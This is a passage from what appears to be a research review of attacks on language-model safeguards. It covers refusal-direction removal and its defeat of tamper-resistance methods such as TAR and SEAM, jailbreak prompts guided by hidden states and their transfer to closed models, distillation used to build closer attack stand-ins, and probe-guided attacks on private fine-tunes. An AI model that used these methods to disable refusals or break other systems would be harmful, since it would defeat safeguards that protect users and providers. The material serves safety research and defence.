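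The individual figures are uncertain because Young ran each search only once for the four larger pairs. When Young repeated the searches on the smallest pair, refusal rates changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2, and the 14-point ARA difference disappeared. Only OLMo's increase after direction-based removal was larger than this variation under both of Young's estimates of it. Gemma's small increase came entirely from 200 requests for malicious code, and on the public test sets the newer Gemma refused slightly less. Nobody has checked the judge against human labels on edited models.

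An attacker cares less about these averages than about the best edit available. Before editing, the five newer models refused 74 to 90% of the requests. The most effective of Young's edits lowered this to between 0.6% and 18%. One direction-based edit failed completely on Gemma 4, which still refused 90% of the requests, but ARA lowered its refusal rate to 0.6%.

Even these figures are upper limits on how often the models would refuse after a determined attack, because Young stopped each search after 100 trials and ruled out edits that changed the model's behaviour on harmless prompts too much. For two of the newest models, edited versions that other people had already published refused less often than Young's. One version of Qwen 3.8 refused 1.4% of the requests, compared with 14.0% for Young's best edit, and one version of OLMo 3.1 refused 0.7%, compared with 10.8%.

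### Safeguards built to survive tampering

Some developers train models to resist harmful fine-tuning. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and teaches the model to keep refusing after them. SEAM trains the model so that harmful fine-tuning damages its general abilities. Both assume that the attacker will fine-tune, but the attacker may not need to if the model already has the harmful knowledge.

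In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested protected models against refusal removal and prefilling. They report that these attacks raised success rates from below 10% to between 16% and 97%. Refusal removal accounted for most of the increase. The table gives success rates on Llama 3.1 8B before and after refusal removal for three sets of requests, as scored by a HarmBench classifier.

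| Safeguard | BeaverTails (%) | AdvBench (%) | HarmBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13 → 85 | 5 → 97 | 7 → 97 |
| With SEAM | 2 → 73 | 0 → 96 | 1 → 93 |
| With TAR | 5 → 26 | 4 → 62 | 29 → 33 |

SEAM gave almost no protection. TAR did better, but it started at 29% on HarmBench, an exception to the "below 10%" summary. The 33% after removal is probably too low, since the paper elsewhere reports 77% for what it describes as the same search. TAR also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68% to 47%.

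These rates count a request as broken if any of 96 differently edited copies of the model answered it, which overstates what one edit can do. With a single edit chosen in advance, success against SEAM was 58% on BeaverTails and 84% on AdvBench, but only 8% on HarmBench. Ten edits chosen in advance recovered about 85% of the full success rate on average. An attacker may therefore need several edited copies of a protected model, but doesn't need to search for a new prompt for each request.

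Prefilling was much weaker in Kuo and colleagues' tests than in Struppek and colleagues' tests. On BeaverTails, it raised the success rate on the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model only from 13% to 20%. Kuo and colleagues used the same generic opening for every request, while Struppek and colleagues had a model write openings to fit each request.

Kuo and colleagues also trained a model against simulated refusal removal. In a separate test on Llama 3.1 8B, this cut the success rate of refusal removal from 99% to 65% but did not protect against fine-tuning. Combining it with TAR cut the success rate of fine-tuning from 77% to 43%, while removal succeeded 67% of the time. Other defences hide the refusal direction or add false ones. Young cites one that cut a removal attack's success rate on Llama 3 8B from 89% to 18%, but warns that such defences may fail against methods such as ARA, which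 don't need to find the direction.

A wider test, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gave similar results. It applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, five of them with added defences. The researchers tuned each attack and kept the most harmful version of the model that lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning. Every model reached at least 0.74 under the attack that worked best on it, on a scale from 0 to 1 for how willing, specific and convincing the answers are. Hossain and colleagues add that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers have confirmed only several hundred.

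### Where text still matters

An attacker who can read a model's hidden states but not change anything has to use a text jailbreak. This situation matters mainly for private models, since an attacker can download a public one and edit it instead.

Text is also the natural choice when the target is someone else's model, because editing a model changes only the attacker's own copy. An edited model can still help write the text. Struppek and colleagues used one to write most of their openings because an ordinary model might have refused.

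A third possible reason to prefer text is that editing can damage the model, though usually only slightly. Across Young's 42 main edited models, the average score on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and following instructions changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. But one additional edit of Gemma 4 lowered the average by 21.4 points and the score on a coding test by 53, even though it met Young's limit on changes to harmless behaviour. In an earlier comparison that Young cites, mathematics scores changed by between −18.8 and +1.5 points.

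Edits can also change a model's judgement on subjects unrelated to refusal. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compares edited and original versions of a Gemma 4 and a Qwen 3 model. The edited versions bet on a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen, and used fewer words of uncertainty when criticising their own answers. None of the four versions showed economic skill.

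But this is a weak reason to prefer guided text. Kuo and colleagues note that an attacker can keep the original model for ordinary work and use the edited copy only for requests the original refuses. The attacker can also try another edit, or prefill the answer and leave the weights intact. Jailbreak prompts can reduce the quality of answers too. Young cites work by Nikolić and colleagues in which jailbreaks cut accuracy by up to 92% on harmless subjects that the researchers had trained models to refuse.

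### What an edited model can do

Removing refusal makes a model willing to help but doesn't give it new abilities. *Willing but Unable* (Carleo, Liguori and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Coder. The researchers asked each model to rewrite safe Python programs to contain a specified security flaw. Three automatic tools checked the results, and two of the researchers reviewed every program the tools flagged.

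| Model size | Refusals before editing | Success after editing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | Almost none | 25–48% |
| 7 billion | 73% on one set of programs, 5% on the other | 89–90% |
| 14 billion | 100% | 88–97% |

After editing, all three models almost never refused, but the smallest still failed at least half the time. It had rarely refused before editing either, so it failed because it lacked the ability. The two larger models did about equally well, probably because the task was easy for both. Carleo and colleagues studied only one flaw in one programming language, and a harder task might have shown a difference between the two models.

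On other tasks, removal makes a model much more compliant but barely more useful. *Ablating Safety* (2026) therefore proposes scoring usefulness and risk separately. Young quotes results from that paper in which removing a single direction raised the rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, but the score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50. In Young's main tests, the HarmBench classifier labeled only about three-quarters of the edited models' non-refusals as harmful.

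Dombrowski and colleagues combine willingness and ability in one measure. They multiply a, the share of questions about dangerous subjects that a model answers correctly, by c, the share of harmful requests it complies with. If an edit leaves the model's knowledge unchanged, the increase in dangerous capability is

a × (c after − c before).

Suppose an edit raises compliance from 10% to 90%. A model that answers 40% of the questions correctly gains 0.32 on this measure, and one that answers 70% correctly gains 0.56. The same edit is therefore more dangerous on a more knowledgeable model. Dombrowski and colleagues found that larger models gained more dangerous capability when they removed the safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters.

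The measure is crude because the knowledge questions are multiple choice with four options, so guessing alone scores 25%, and picking the right option is much easier than guiding someone through a dangerous project. But it shows why guided prompts add so little risk when people run the model themselves. A prompt can only raise compliance, and an edit can already bring compliance close to its maximum. The risk depends mostly on what the model knows and can do, and on whether any safeguard survives editing and fine-tuning.

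A more durable safeguard would remove the dangerous knowledge itself, so that an attacker who disabled refusal would gain little. This is hard to do after training. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes tests of methods for deleting knowledge from trained models, using harmless facts and coding skills as stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. None of the methods resisted tampering while preserving both closely related and unrelated skills.

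Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data. Casper and colleagues conclude that this can give lasting protection when it covers a whole scientific field, and several teams have greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks this way. Filtering worked poorly for narrower scientific topics and for general tendencies such as toxicity, and one attempt with OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. Even successful filtering only makes an attack harder, because someone with enough data and computing power can train the model on what its developer left out.

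## Do prompts prepared on one model work on another?

Prompts prepared on one model often work on another, but most of that success seems to come from how the attack rewrites the request. In the few tests on closed models that isolate the effect of hidden states, using them raised the success rate by between 0 and about 15 percentage points.

An attacker can't read a closed model's hidden states, so they have to guide the search with a model they can run and then send the finished prompt to the target. The attack works only if the prompt transfers, meaning that it also jailbreaks the target. Hidden-state access adds to the threat only if prompts prepared with it transfer better than prompts prepared without it.

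### Early tests with suffixes

In 2024, Lin and colleagues took the prompts that GCG and AutoDAN had produced for 100 requests on Llama 2 7B, with and without hidden-state guidance, and tried them on six other models. The first row gives the results on Llama 2 7B.

| Success rate (%) | GCG | Guided GCG | AutoDAN | Guided AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (source) | 40 | 75 | 11 | 13 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
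| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Vicuna 7B | 8 | 15 | 35 | 34 |
| Gemma 7B | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 30 | 24 | 7 | 2 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Guidance nearly doubled GCG's success rate on the source model but helped little on other models. On GPT-3.5, the guided suffixes succeeded on 24% of requests and the unguided ones on 30%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Neither kind succeeded on more than 1% of requests on GPT-4. The guided suffixes did slightly better on the four open-weight targets, by at most 7 percentage points.

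Lin and colleagues suggest that models encode harmfulness differently because developers use different architectures, data and training methods. A direction computed on Llama 2 would then be a poor guide to GPT-4. As further evidence, they note that paraphrasing the guided GCG prompts cut their success rate on Llama 2 7B from 75% to 5% and changed the hidden states mainly in the two dimensions that carry harmfulness.

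But the unguided suffixes also transferred badly, and paraphrasing cut their success from 40% to 1%. A simpler explanation is that GCG suffixes depend on their exact tokens, whatever the search optimizes for. The searches also stopped at the first success, so many of the prompts may have barely worked on Llama 2.

GPT-3.5 was an easy target even for *TAO-Attack* (2026), a suffix search that does not use hidden states. A suffix prepared on Vicuna 7B succeeded on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but success rates were low on GPT-4 Turbo and on the Flash versions of Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 2. Vicuna's developers trained it on people's conversations with ChatGPT, which may have made it an unusually good stand-in for GPT-3.5.

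### Why text can transfer when hidden states differ

Two models can react to a prompt in the same way even if their hidden states look nothing alike. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, prove this for a simple case. Suppose a model turns a text x into a hidden state φ(x) and computes its output as w · φ(x). A second model holds the same information in different coordinates, so its hidden state is Q⁻¹φ(x) and its output weights are Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. Its output is

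(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x),

which is the same as the first model's for every possible text. Any prompt that breaks one model therefore breaks the other.

By contrast, adding a vector δ directly to the hidden state changes the first model's output by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ). If Q is a random rotation, the best δ for the first model is as likely to push the second model's output the wrong way as the right way. The size of its effect on the second model averages about √(2/(πH)) of its effect on the first, where H is the width of the hidden state. For a width of 4,096, that is about 1.2%.

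Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern in real language models. The soft prompts they prepared (sequences of vectors that an attacker feeds into a model in place of words) mostly had no effect on separately developed models of the same width. The average cosine similarity between two such models' hidden states was below 0.05, so their coordinates were almost unrelated.

They also prepared text suffixes on pairs of models that can process both images and text, and tested them on 14 others without images. The same suffix could succeed on anywhere from 0 to 100% of requests, depending on the target. It tended to do better on targets built on the same language model as the source.

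Text chosen with a refusal direction could therefore transfer to other models even if Lin and colleagues are right that the direction itself is specific to one model. The proof only shows that this is possible, because real models do not compute identical functions. The soft prompts are also imperfect evidence, since their success varied a lot between runs even on the model used to prepare them.

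### AGILE on commercial models

AGILE, which rewrites a request and then edits it using hidden states, transfers far better than Lin and colleagues' suffixes. Wang and colleagues prepared prompts on Llama 3 8B for 200 HarmBench requests and tried them on 12 other models. The table compares AGILE with some competing attacks on four large commercial models.

| Success rate (%) | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 |
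|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGILE | 60.5 | 12.0 | 57.5 | 73.0 |
| ReNeLLM | 57.5 | 11.5 | 63.0 | 58.0 |
| ActorBreaker | 21.5 | 21.0 | 19.5 | 27.5 |
| Crescendo | 18.0 | 12.0 | 17.0 | 23.5 |
| GCG | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.0 |

ReNeLLM rewrites the request and places it inside another task, without access to any model's internals. It did about as well as AGILE on three of the four models. With 200 requests, chance could explain both its 3-point deficit on GPT-4o and its 5.5-point lead on Gemini. AGILE was clearly ahead only on DeepSeek-V3, which Wang and colleagues list as closed although DeepSeek has published its weights. On Claude, the best attack was ActorBreaker, which works over a conversation and also needs no access to internals.

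The comparison probably understates how well ReNeLLM and ActorBreaker can do, because Wang and colleagues prepared those prompts on Llama 3 8B too. A real attacker could run either method directly against the target and learn from its replies. An attacker who needed to try many of AGILE's 25 candidate prompts for a request would have to send the provider a series of suspicious messages.

AGILE's lead was larger on the eight other targets, all open-weight models with about 3 to 72 billion parameters. It succeeded on 62 to 79% of requests, 12 to 30 percentage points more than the next-best attack. Larger size did not protect models, as AGILE succeeded on 76% of requests to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the same rate as on the much smaller source model.

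Newer models have since superseded all four of the commercial models in the table, so these rates do not describe what customers use now.

### How much of the transfer comes from hidden states?

Wang and colleagues' ablation suggests that rewriting the prompts accounts for most of the attack's success, but they ran it only on models they attacked directly. They did not test rewritten prompts without the guided edits on GPT-4o, which would have shown whether the edits help there.

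Their other results give an indirect estimate. On five open-weight models, they compared direct attacks, in which the target's own hidden states guide the prompts, with attacks guided by Llama 3 8B's hidden states. Direct attacks had success rates 0 to 8 points higher. (For three of the models, the direct-attack rates in this comparison are slightly lower than in their main results. Using the main results gives a range of 0 to 10.5 points.) The small difference could mean that edits guided by one model also work on others, or that the edits have little effect on any model.

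*xJailbreak* (Lee, Ni and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring the effect on closed models. The attack trains a small program, the agent, to choose among ten ways of rewriting a request. An uncensored version of Llama 3 8B does the rewriting, and the attack uses that model's hidden states to score how far each rewrite has moved from the centre of the harmful prompts toward the centre of the harmless ones. The agent's reward combines this score with a rating of how well the rewrite keeps the original intent.

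Lee and colleagues then removed the hidden-state score from the reward and, in a separate test, replaced the agent with random choices.

| Success rate (%) | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 75 | 78 | 80 | 63 |
| Random choice of rewrites | 73 | 63 | 77 | 62 |
| Agent trained without the hidden-state score | 63 | 36 | 64 | 58 |

The full attack beat random choice by 15 points on GPT-4o mini but by only 1 to 3 points on the other models. Random choice is the fairer comparison for judging how much hidden states help, because an attacker without them could easily use it. Removing the hidden-state score led to larger drops, 12 points on GPT-4o and 42 on GPT-4o mini, but the agent trained without it did worse than random choice on all four models. Training on intent alone seems to have taught that agent to choose badly.

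Each result comes from one run on 100 requests, so differences of 1 to 3 points are not meaningful, while the 15-point gain is probably real. The attack also checks the target's reply after each rewrite and tries again if the rewrite failed. It therefore doesn't rely on transfer alone, because it gets feedback that an attacker preparing prompts entirely offline would not have.

Lee and colleagues say that the direction from harmful to harmless is consistent across models, which seems to contradict Lin and colleagues. Lee and colleagues' evidence is that Llama, Qwen and other open models all separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. This does not show that rewriting a prompt to move it toward the harmless side in Llama will also move it that way in GPT-4o.

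The best evidence that hidden states can improve transfer comes from within one model family. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Front-Door Adjustment for Robust Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs*, made one pool of rewritten requests and chose from it in three ways, using Llama 2 7B as the source. They then sent the chosen prompts to the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. The average success rates were:

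- 22.5% when they chose at random
- 44.2% when they chose the prompts that worked best on the source
- 54.9% when they chose by the source's internal features, keeping those related to the task and reducing those related to refusal

Since all the prompts came from the same pool, the last 11 points can't be due to better rewriting. But Meta trained all three models, probably on much the same data, so the result might not hold for another company's model. The absolute rates are also hard to reconcile with earlier work. In this study, GCG suffixes transferred from Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 13B on 31.6% of requests, while none of 100 transferred in Lin and colleagues' test.

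### Predicting which jailbreaks will transfer

An attacker choosing among several open models would want to know which one most resembles the target. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied this with 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, ranging from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers per prompt from each model. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how helpful and harmful it was. A prompt's strength is the average score of its answers on the source model, and it succeeds on the target model if at least one answer scores 0.5 or higher.

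Hidden states from different models can't be compared number by number, so Angell and colleagues compared which prompts each model places close together. They gave every model the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded the last token's hidden state about 80% of the way through the layers. For each prompt, they then found the 100 others with the closest hidden states. If G is the set of all these neighbour links in one model and G′ the set in another, their similarity is

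m = |G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|,

the number of links the models share divided by the number that appear in either. Two models that agree on 50 of each prompt's 100 neighbours have a similarity of 50/150, or 0.33. Rotating or rescaling one model's hidden states does not change the result, which avoids the problem of unrelated coordinates.

Transfer was measured by how well a prompt's strength on the source model predicted its success on the target model. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that worked on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed. A value of 0.5 means that strength on the source predicts success on the target no better than chance.

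The 20 models form 380 ordered pairs, or 190 comparisons after averaging the two directions. Strong jailbreaks were more likely to transfer. No pair of very similar models had poor transfer, but some dissimilar pairs had good transfer, so low similarity does not mean that a target is safe.

The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which Angell and colleagues take as a sign that it strengthens with scale. But only six of their models are that large, and three of those are 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama, so the trend could mostly reflect similarities and shared weaknesses within one model family. The researchers also chose the 80% depth because it predicted transfer best, which makes the relationship look somewhat stronger than it would on new models.

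AUROC can also be high for a target model that resists almost every prompt, if the few that succeed were among the strongest on the source model. This makes AUROC more useful to an attacker for deciding which prompts to try first than for estimating how many will work.

### Training a closer stand-in

Angell and colleagues then tried to make source models more like their targets by distillation. They used three pairs from different families, with Qwen 2.5 7B learning from Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B from Qwen 2.5 7B, and Qwen 2.5 14B from Gemma 2 27B. They trained each source on its target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and added the source's own refusals of harmful requests so that it would keep refusing them. The target never received a harmful request during this training.

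Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 for the Gemma pair, which means the two models went from sharing about 44 of each prompt's 100 neighbours to sharing about 59. For the other two pairs, it rose by 0.10 to 0.12. Most of the change came early in training, so an attacker might need fewer than 52,000 answers. Distilling between models of the same family hardly changed their similarity, perhaps because they were already so similar.

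Transfer improved for all three pairs, both for the fixed set of jailbreaks and for new GCG suffixes prepared on the distilled models. The paper's main text plots these gains without stating their size. Angell and colleagues conclude that similarity causes transfer, but distillation also changes the source model's writing style and possibly how firmly it refuses, and either could affect which prompts look strong enough to try.

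The preparation is a concern for providers because tens of thousands of ordinary questions would not trigger a filter that looks for harmful requests, although a provider might notice the volume. The attacker could then work on the distilled model in private, with full access to its hidden states. The experiment did not demonstrate this attack on a commercial model, since all three targets were open-weight models of at most 27 billion parameters. The new suffixes also relied on gradients and on removing the source model's refusal direction, so the experiment does not show how much an attacker would gain from reading hidden states alone.

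### Newer closed models

No one appears to have published a test of a text jailbreak guided by hidden states on a closed model released in 2026. The nearest evidence comes from attacks that use other internal signals, on models from 2025.

*Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses attention scores from Qwen3 8B. Its prompts succeeded on 64.0% of requests to OpenAI's o4-mini and 71.3% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The next-best attack, AutoRAN, reached 50.0% and 52.0%, and ReNeLLM reached 23.3% and 25.3%. The test used only prompts that had already worked on Qwen3 8B, which probably raised the rates. Even so, the results show that prompts prepared on a small open model can break some closed reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

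In *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the newest closed models. Their attack uses gradients to adjust the vectors that represent a prompt at the model's input, then turns the result back into text. They prepared prompts on Qwen 2.5 14B using two searches. The high-value search looks for prompts that work reliably on Qwen, and the sensitivity search looks for prompts where a small change could tip the model between refusing and answering.

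| Success rate (%) | High-value search | Sensitivity search | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.1 | 25.5 | 20.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4 | 35.6 | 29.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.9 | 43.5 | 36.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.1 | 48.3 | 41.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.5 | 52.3 | 41.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 52.7 | 68.5 | 60.6 |

The closed models resisted better than the open ones. Wu and colleagues note that filters around the closed models, their size or their safety training could explain the difference, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

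Some of the success comes from the jailbreak prompts the searches started with. Without changes, these prompts succeeded on 21.4% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B and 35.4% to Qwen 3.5 9B. Preparing them on Qwen 2.5 14B added 20 to 28 percentage points to the starting rate across the six open targets in the main comparison. That comparison gives no starting rates for the closed models, so the gain there is unknown.

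The results also complicate Angell and colleagues' findings. Qwen 2.5 7B comes from the same generation of models as the source model, yet it was no more vulnerable than models from Google or Mistral. The high-value search also did better than the other search on the source model but worse on every other model. Angell and colleagues compared individual prompts, while Wu and colleagues compared two ways of searching, so they can both be right. An attacker who uses a model's internals to optimize a prompt for that model may still make the prompt less effective against others.

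## Are private fine-tunes of public models exposed?

A private fine-tune can inherit weaknesses from the public model it came from. In tests on small models, attackers prepared prompts using hidden states from only the public base model. These prompts succeeded on 63 to 89% of requests to its fine-tunes, depending on the base, while plain GCG suffixes prepared on the same bases succeeded on 9 to 40%. These results come from one research group, which made the fine-tunes itself and used no moderation filters.

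As with other chat products built on open-weight models, the attacker gets only text from the company's service but can read the hidden states of the public base model. Fine-tuning on the company's own data changes the base model's weights in ways only the company knows. If those changes alter the hidden states only slightly, the base model's hidden states are a good guide to the private model.

### How much does fine-tuning change a model?

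*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama 2 7B with six models that other developers made from it. For the three with the least extra training (5 million to 1.8 billion tokens), the cosine similarity between the old and new weights was above 0.99. It was 0.53 for Code Llama and 0.51 for Llemma, which were trained on a further 500 to 700 billion tokens.

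The hidden states seem to have changed less than the weights, though the evidence is weak. *REEF* (2024) introduced a score for how similarly two models arrange the same set of inputs, and all six models scored at least 0.995 against Llama 2. But Tang and colleagues showed that the statistic behind this score can give 0.976 for two unrelated sets of random numbers. After they corrected this error, models with no common origin still averaged 0.69.

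Their own measure tracks how much each layer changes the hidden state. The six Llama 2 derivatives scored above 0.999 on it, while unrelated models in a larger test averaged 0.25. This is better evidence that a fine-tune processes text much as its base does, although it doesn't measure refusal directly.

Refusal also tends to survive ordinary fine-tuning. The fine-tunes that Tan and colleagues tested refused nearly all plain harmful requests. The attack therefore depends on the fine-tunes keeping the base model's weaknesses along with its safety training.

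### Predicting which prompts will carry over

Tan and colleagues first generated GCG suffixes on several base models, without hidden-state guidance. The suffixes worked better on fine-tunes of the base model they were generated on than on fine-tunes of other models.

They then tested whether the base model's hidden states could be used to predict which prompts would also work on its fine-tunes. They prepared GCG prompts for 400 requests, recorded the base model's hidden states for each prompt, and tried the prompts on five fine-tunes. At every layer, they trained a probe (a simple classifier that reads hidden states) on the results from four of the fine-tunes and used it to predict the results on the fifth. For Llama 2 7B, accuracy was about 75% or higher from around the 15th of its 32 layers onward, even when the fifth model had been trained on mathematics and the other four had not.

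Random guessing would score 50% if half of the test prompts had carried over. Tan and colleagues balanced their data this way in a related experiment and probably did so here too. They don't say whether the test prompts were also used to train the probe. If they were, the probe could have scored well partly by recognising prompts that had worked on the other four models. The success of prompts chosen with the probe is stronger evidence than its score.

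### How often the guided prompts worked

The attack, called Probe-Guided Projection (PGP), uses two signals from the base model's deeper layers. The first indicates that a prompt will jailbreak the base model, and the second that the jailbreak will also work on its fine-tunes. PGP favours wordings that strengthen both. To learn the second signal, the attacker needs at least one other fine-tune of the same base model.

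Tan and colleagues tested PGP on eight base models with about 7 to 13 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each one five times: twice on general instructions, twice on programming and once on mathematics. For each target, they learned the signals from the other four fine-tunes, without feedback from the target. They used 100 AdvBench requests and judged the responses with a HarmBench classifier. A prompt counted as a success only if it worked on both the base model and the fine-tune.

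The table gives the average success rate across each base's five fine-tunes.

| Base model | PGP (%) | Plain GCG, prepared on the base (%) | Best other attack prepared on the base (%) | Best attack that ignores the base (%) | GCG run on the fine-tune itself (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 69.6 | 24.4 | 28.8 | 40.2 | 47.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 62.6 | 9.4 | 26.2 | 25.4 | 29.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.8 | 12.4 | 36.8 | 11.0 | 34.8 |
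| DeepSeek 7B | 89.0 | 17.2 | 78.6 | 19.0 | 43.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 71.0 | 17.8 | 53.8 | 21.8 | 48.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 86.2 | 30.0 | 65.6 | 19.2 | 59.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 67.2 | 24.4 | 42.6 | 14.2 | 65.0 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 85.6 | 39.6 | 70.8 | 21.8 | 70.2 |

The 40.2% for Llama 2 7B doesn't really belong in the column for attacks that didn't use the base model, because it comes from a version of GCG that prepares suffixes on two models at once, and one of them was Llama 2 7B. The same attack succeeded on only 0.6% of requests to fine-tunes of Llama 2 13B. No other attack in that column exceeded 25.4%.

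PGP also beat GCG attacks that had full access to the fine-tunes, though AutoDAN with the same access did better than PGP on four of the eight bases. Keeping the fine-tuned weights private therefore gave little protection. The comparison didn't include PGP guided by the fine-tune's own hidden states, so it doesn't show whether the base's hidden states are as useful.

The results were similar on two other sets of harmful requests, with averages of 54 to 88% on HarmBench and 69 to 93% on MaliciousInstruct.

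To check the judge, two people read 50 answers it had counted as successes on one Llama 2 fine-tune. They found specific, usable harmful content in 37 and vague or incomplete content in the other 13. If that sample is typical, about half of the requests to this fine-tune got usable harmful answers, compared with the 69% that the judge counted as successes.

A real attacker could usually send prompts to the company's service and learn from the replies. When Tan and colleagues allowed this, the attack's success rate on the five Llama 2 7B fine-tunes rose from 66–78% to 75–85%.

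### Where the advantage comes from

PGP does better partly because it is a stronger attack on the base model. It succeeded on 87% of AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B itself, compared with 45% for GCG. Its successful prompts were also more likely to work on the fine-tunes. Dividing the success rates on the Llama 2 7B fine-tunes by those on the base model shows that about 80% of PGP's successful prompts transferred, compared with 54% of GCG's. Across the eight base models, this share ranged from 67 to 89% for PGP and from 36 to 56% for GCG.

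The fairest test of the signals compares the same kind of search with and without them. With a gradient-based search like GCG's, PGP succeeded on 52 to 65% of requests to the five Llama 2 7B fine-tunes, while GCG succeeded on 21 to 27%. The signals added about 30 to 40 percentage points.

With a search based on random edits, the gap was even larger, at 66 to 78% for PGP and 2 to 9% for AutoDAN. This is surprising, since hidden states barely helped AutoDAN on average in Lin and colleagues' tests. PGP reads several layers, which may make its signal more useful, but its search also makes different edits from AutoDAN's, so some of the gap could come from the search.

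It is less clear how much the second signal, which is meant to help the attack carry over, contributes. On one Llama 2 7B fine-tune, PGP succeeded on 65% of requests with this signal at full strength and 56% at a fifth of that strength. The researchers didn't report a test without it. An attacker might therefore get much of the benefit from an ordinary jailbreak signal, without any other fine-tunes.

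The attack's success also depends on the choice of probe, and a probe that predicts which existing prompts will work can still be a poor guide for writing new ones. Replacing the original probe with another simple one of almost the same accuracy reduced the success rate from 69% to 44%. Two other probes, which were more complex, predicted the outcomes more accurately, but prompts guided by them succeeded only 2 to 3% of the time.

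### Other kinds of fine-tuning

Companies often use LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. They may also train the model further on human preferences, compress it, or watermark its output so that others can recognise it. Tan and colleagues tested each of these methods on one fine-tuned model per base model.

| Change to the fine-tune | Change in PGP's success rate (percentage points, range across eight bases) |
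|---|---|
| LoRA instead of full fine-tuning | 0 to +4 |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback after fine-tuning | −13 to −5 |
| Compression to 8 bits | −3 to +6 |
| Compression to 4 bits | −5 to +1 |
| Watermarked output | −2 to +3 |

With 100 requests per model, chance could explain most of these differences. Only the reinforcement learning lowered PGP's success rate on every base model, and PGP still succeeded on 54 to 76% of requests afterwards. In a separate test, adding 1,000 examples of refusals to the fine-tuning data lowered the average success rate by 3 to 20 percentage points.

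PGP also worked on models of other sizes, succeeding on 58 to 85% of requests to fine-tunes of models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and 52 to 64% of requests to fine-tunes of two 70-billion-parameter Llama models. The researchers fine-tuned the largest models only with LoRA, and they acknowledge that full fine-tuning might change the base model's hidden states more and make the attack less effective.

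The attacker doesn't need fine-tunes that resemble the target. Attacks on a programming model succeeded 76% of the time when the signals were learned without any other programming model, and 72% when one was included. Attacks on a general-purpose model succeeded 59% of the time with signals learned from one other fine-tune, and 67% with signals from three.

### Does the attacker need to know the base?

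The attack assumes that the attacker knows which public model the company fine-tuned. To test how much this matters, Tan and colleagues prepared prompts on each base model and tried them on fine-tunes of the others. Prompts prepared on the matching base usually worked best, but many from a different base still succeeded on more than 60% of requests. Success depended heavily on which base the prompts came from, and those from Llama 2 13B averaged only about 37% on other models' fine-tunes.

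Knowing the base therefore helps but is not essential, at least for these targets. The high rates with the wrong base also suggest that some of PGP's success has little to do with inheritance. Its prompts may simply be strong jailbreaks, or the fine-tunes may be easy targets.

Some companies publicly name their base model, and Tan and colleagues give Replit and Phind as examples. Li, Zhang and Meng (2026) note in *AdaptPrint* that other providers hide which model they use, partly to reduce their exposure to attacks designed for it. Nobody seems to have counted how many products fall into each group.

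An attacker can also try to identify the base model from a product's answers. Tan and colleagues say this often works with over 90% accuracy, but one study they cite gives reason to be cautious about that figure. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) tested whether one model derives from another, using over 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters. When the test reported a match, it was right 90 to 95% of the time, but it found only 80 to 90% of the true matches.

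*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) describes a more recent test, which selects multiple-choice questions on which the base model consistently gives an unusual wrong answer, then checks whether the suspect model gives the same one. In one example, a fine-tuned version of Qwen 2.5 7B matched its base on 39 of 40 questions, while a model with a different origin matched on 10. Across 770 pairs of models, the test detected 87.8% of related pairs at a 1% false-alarm rate. In a second experiment that varied how the models were deployed, it detected 93.5%.

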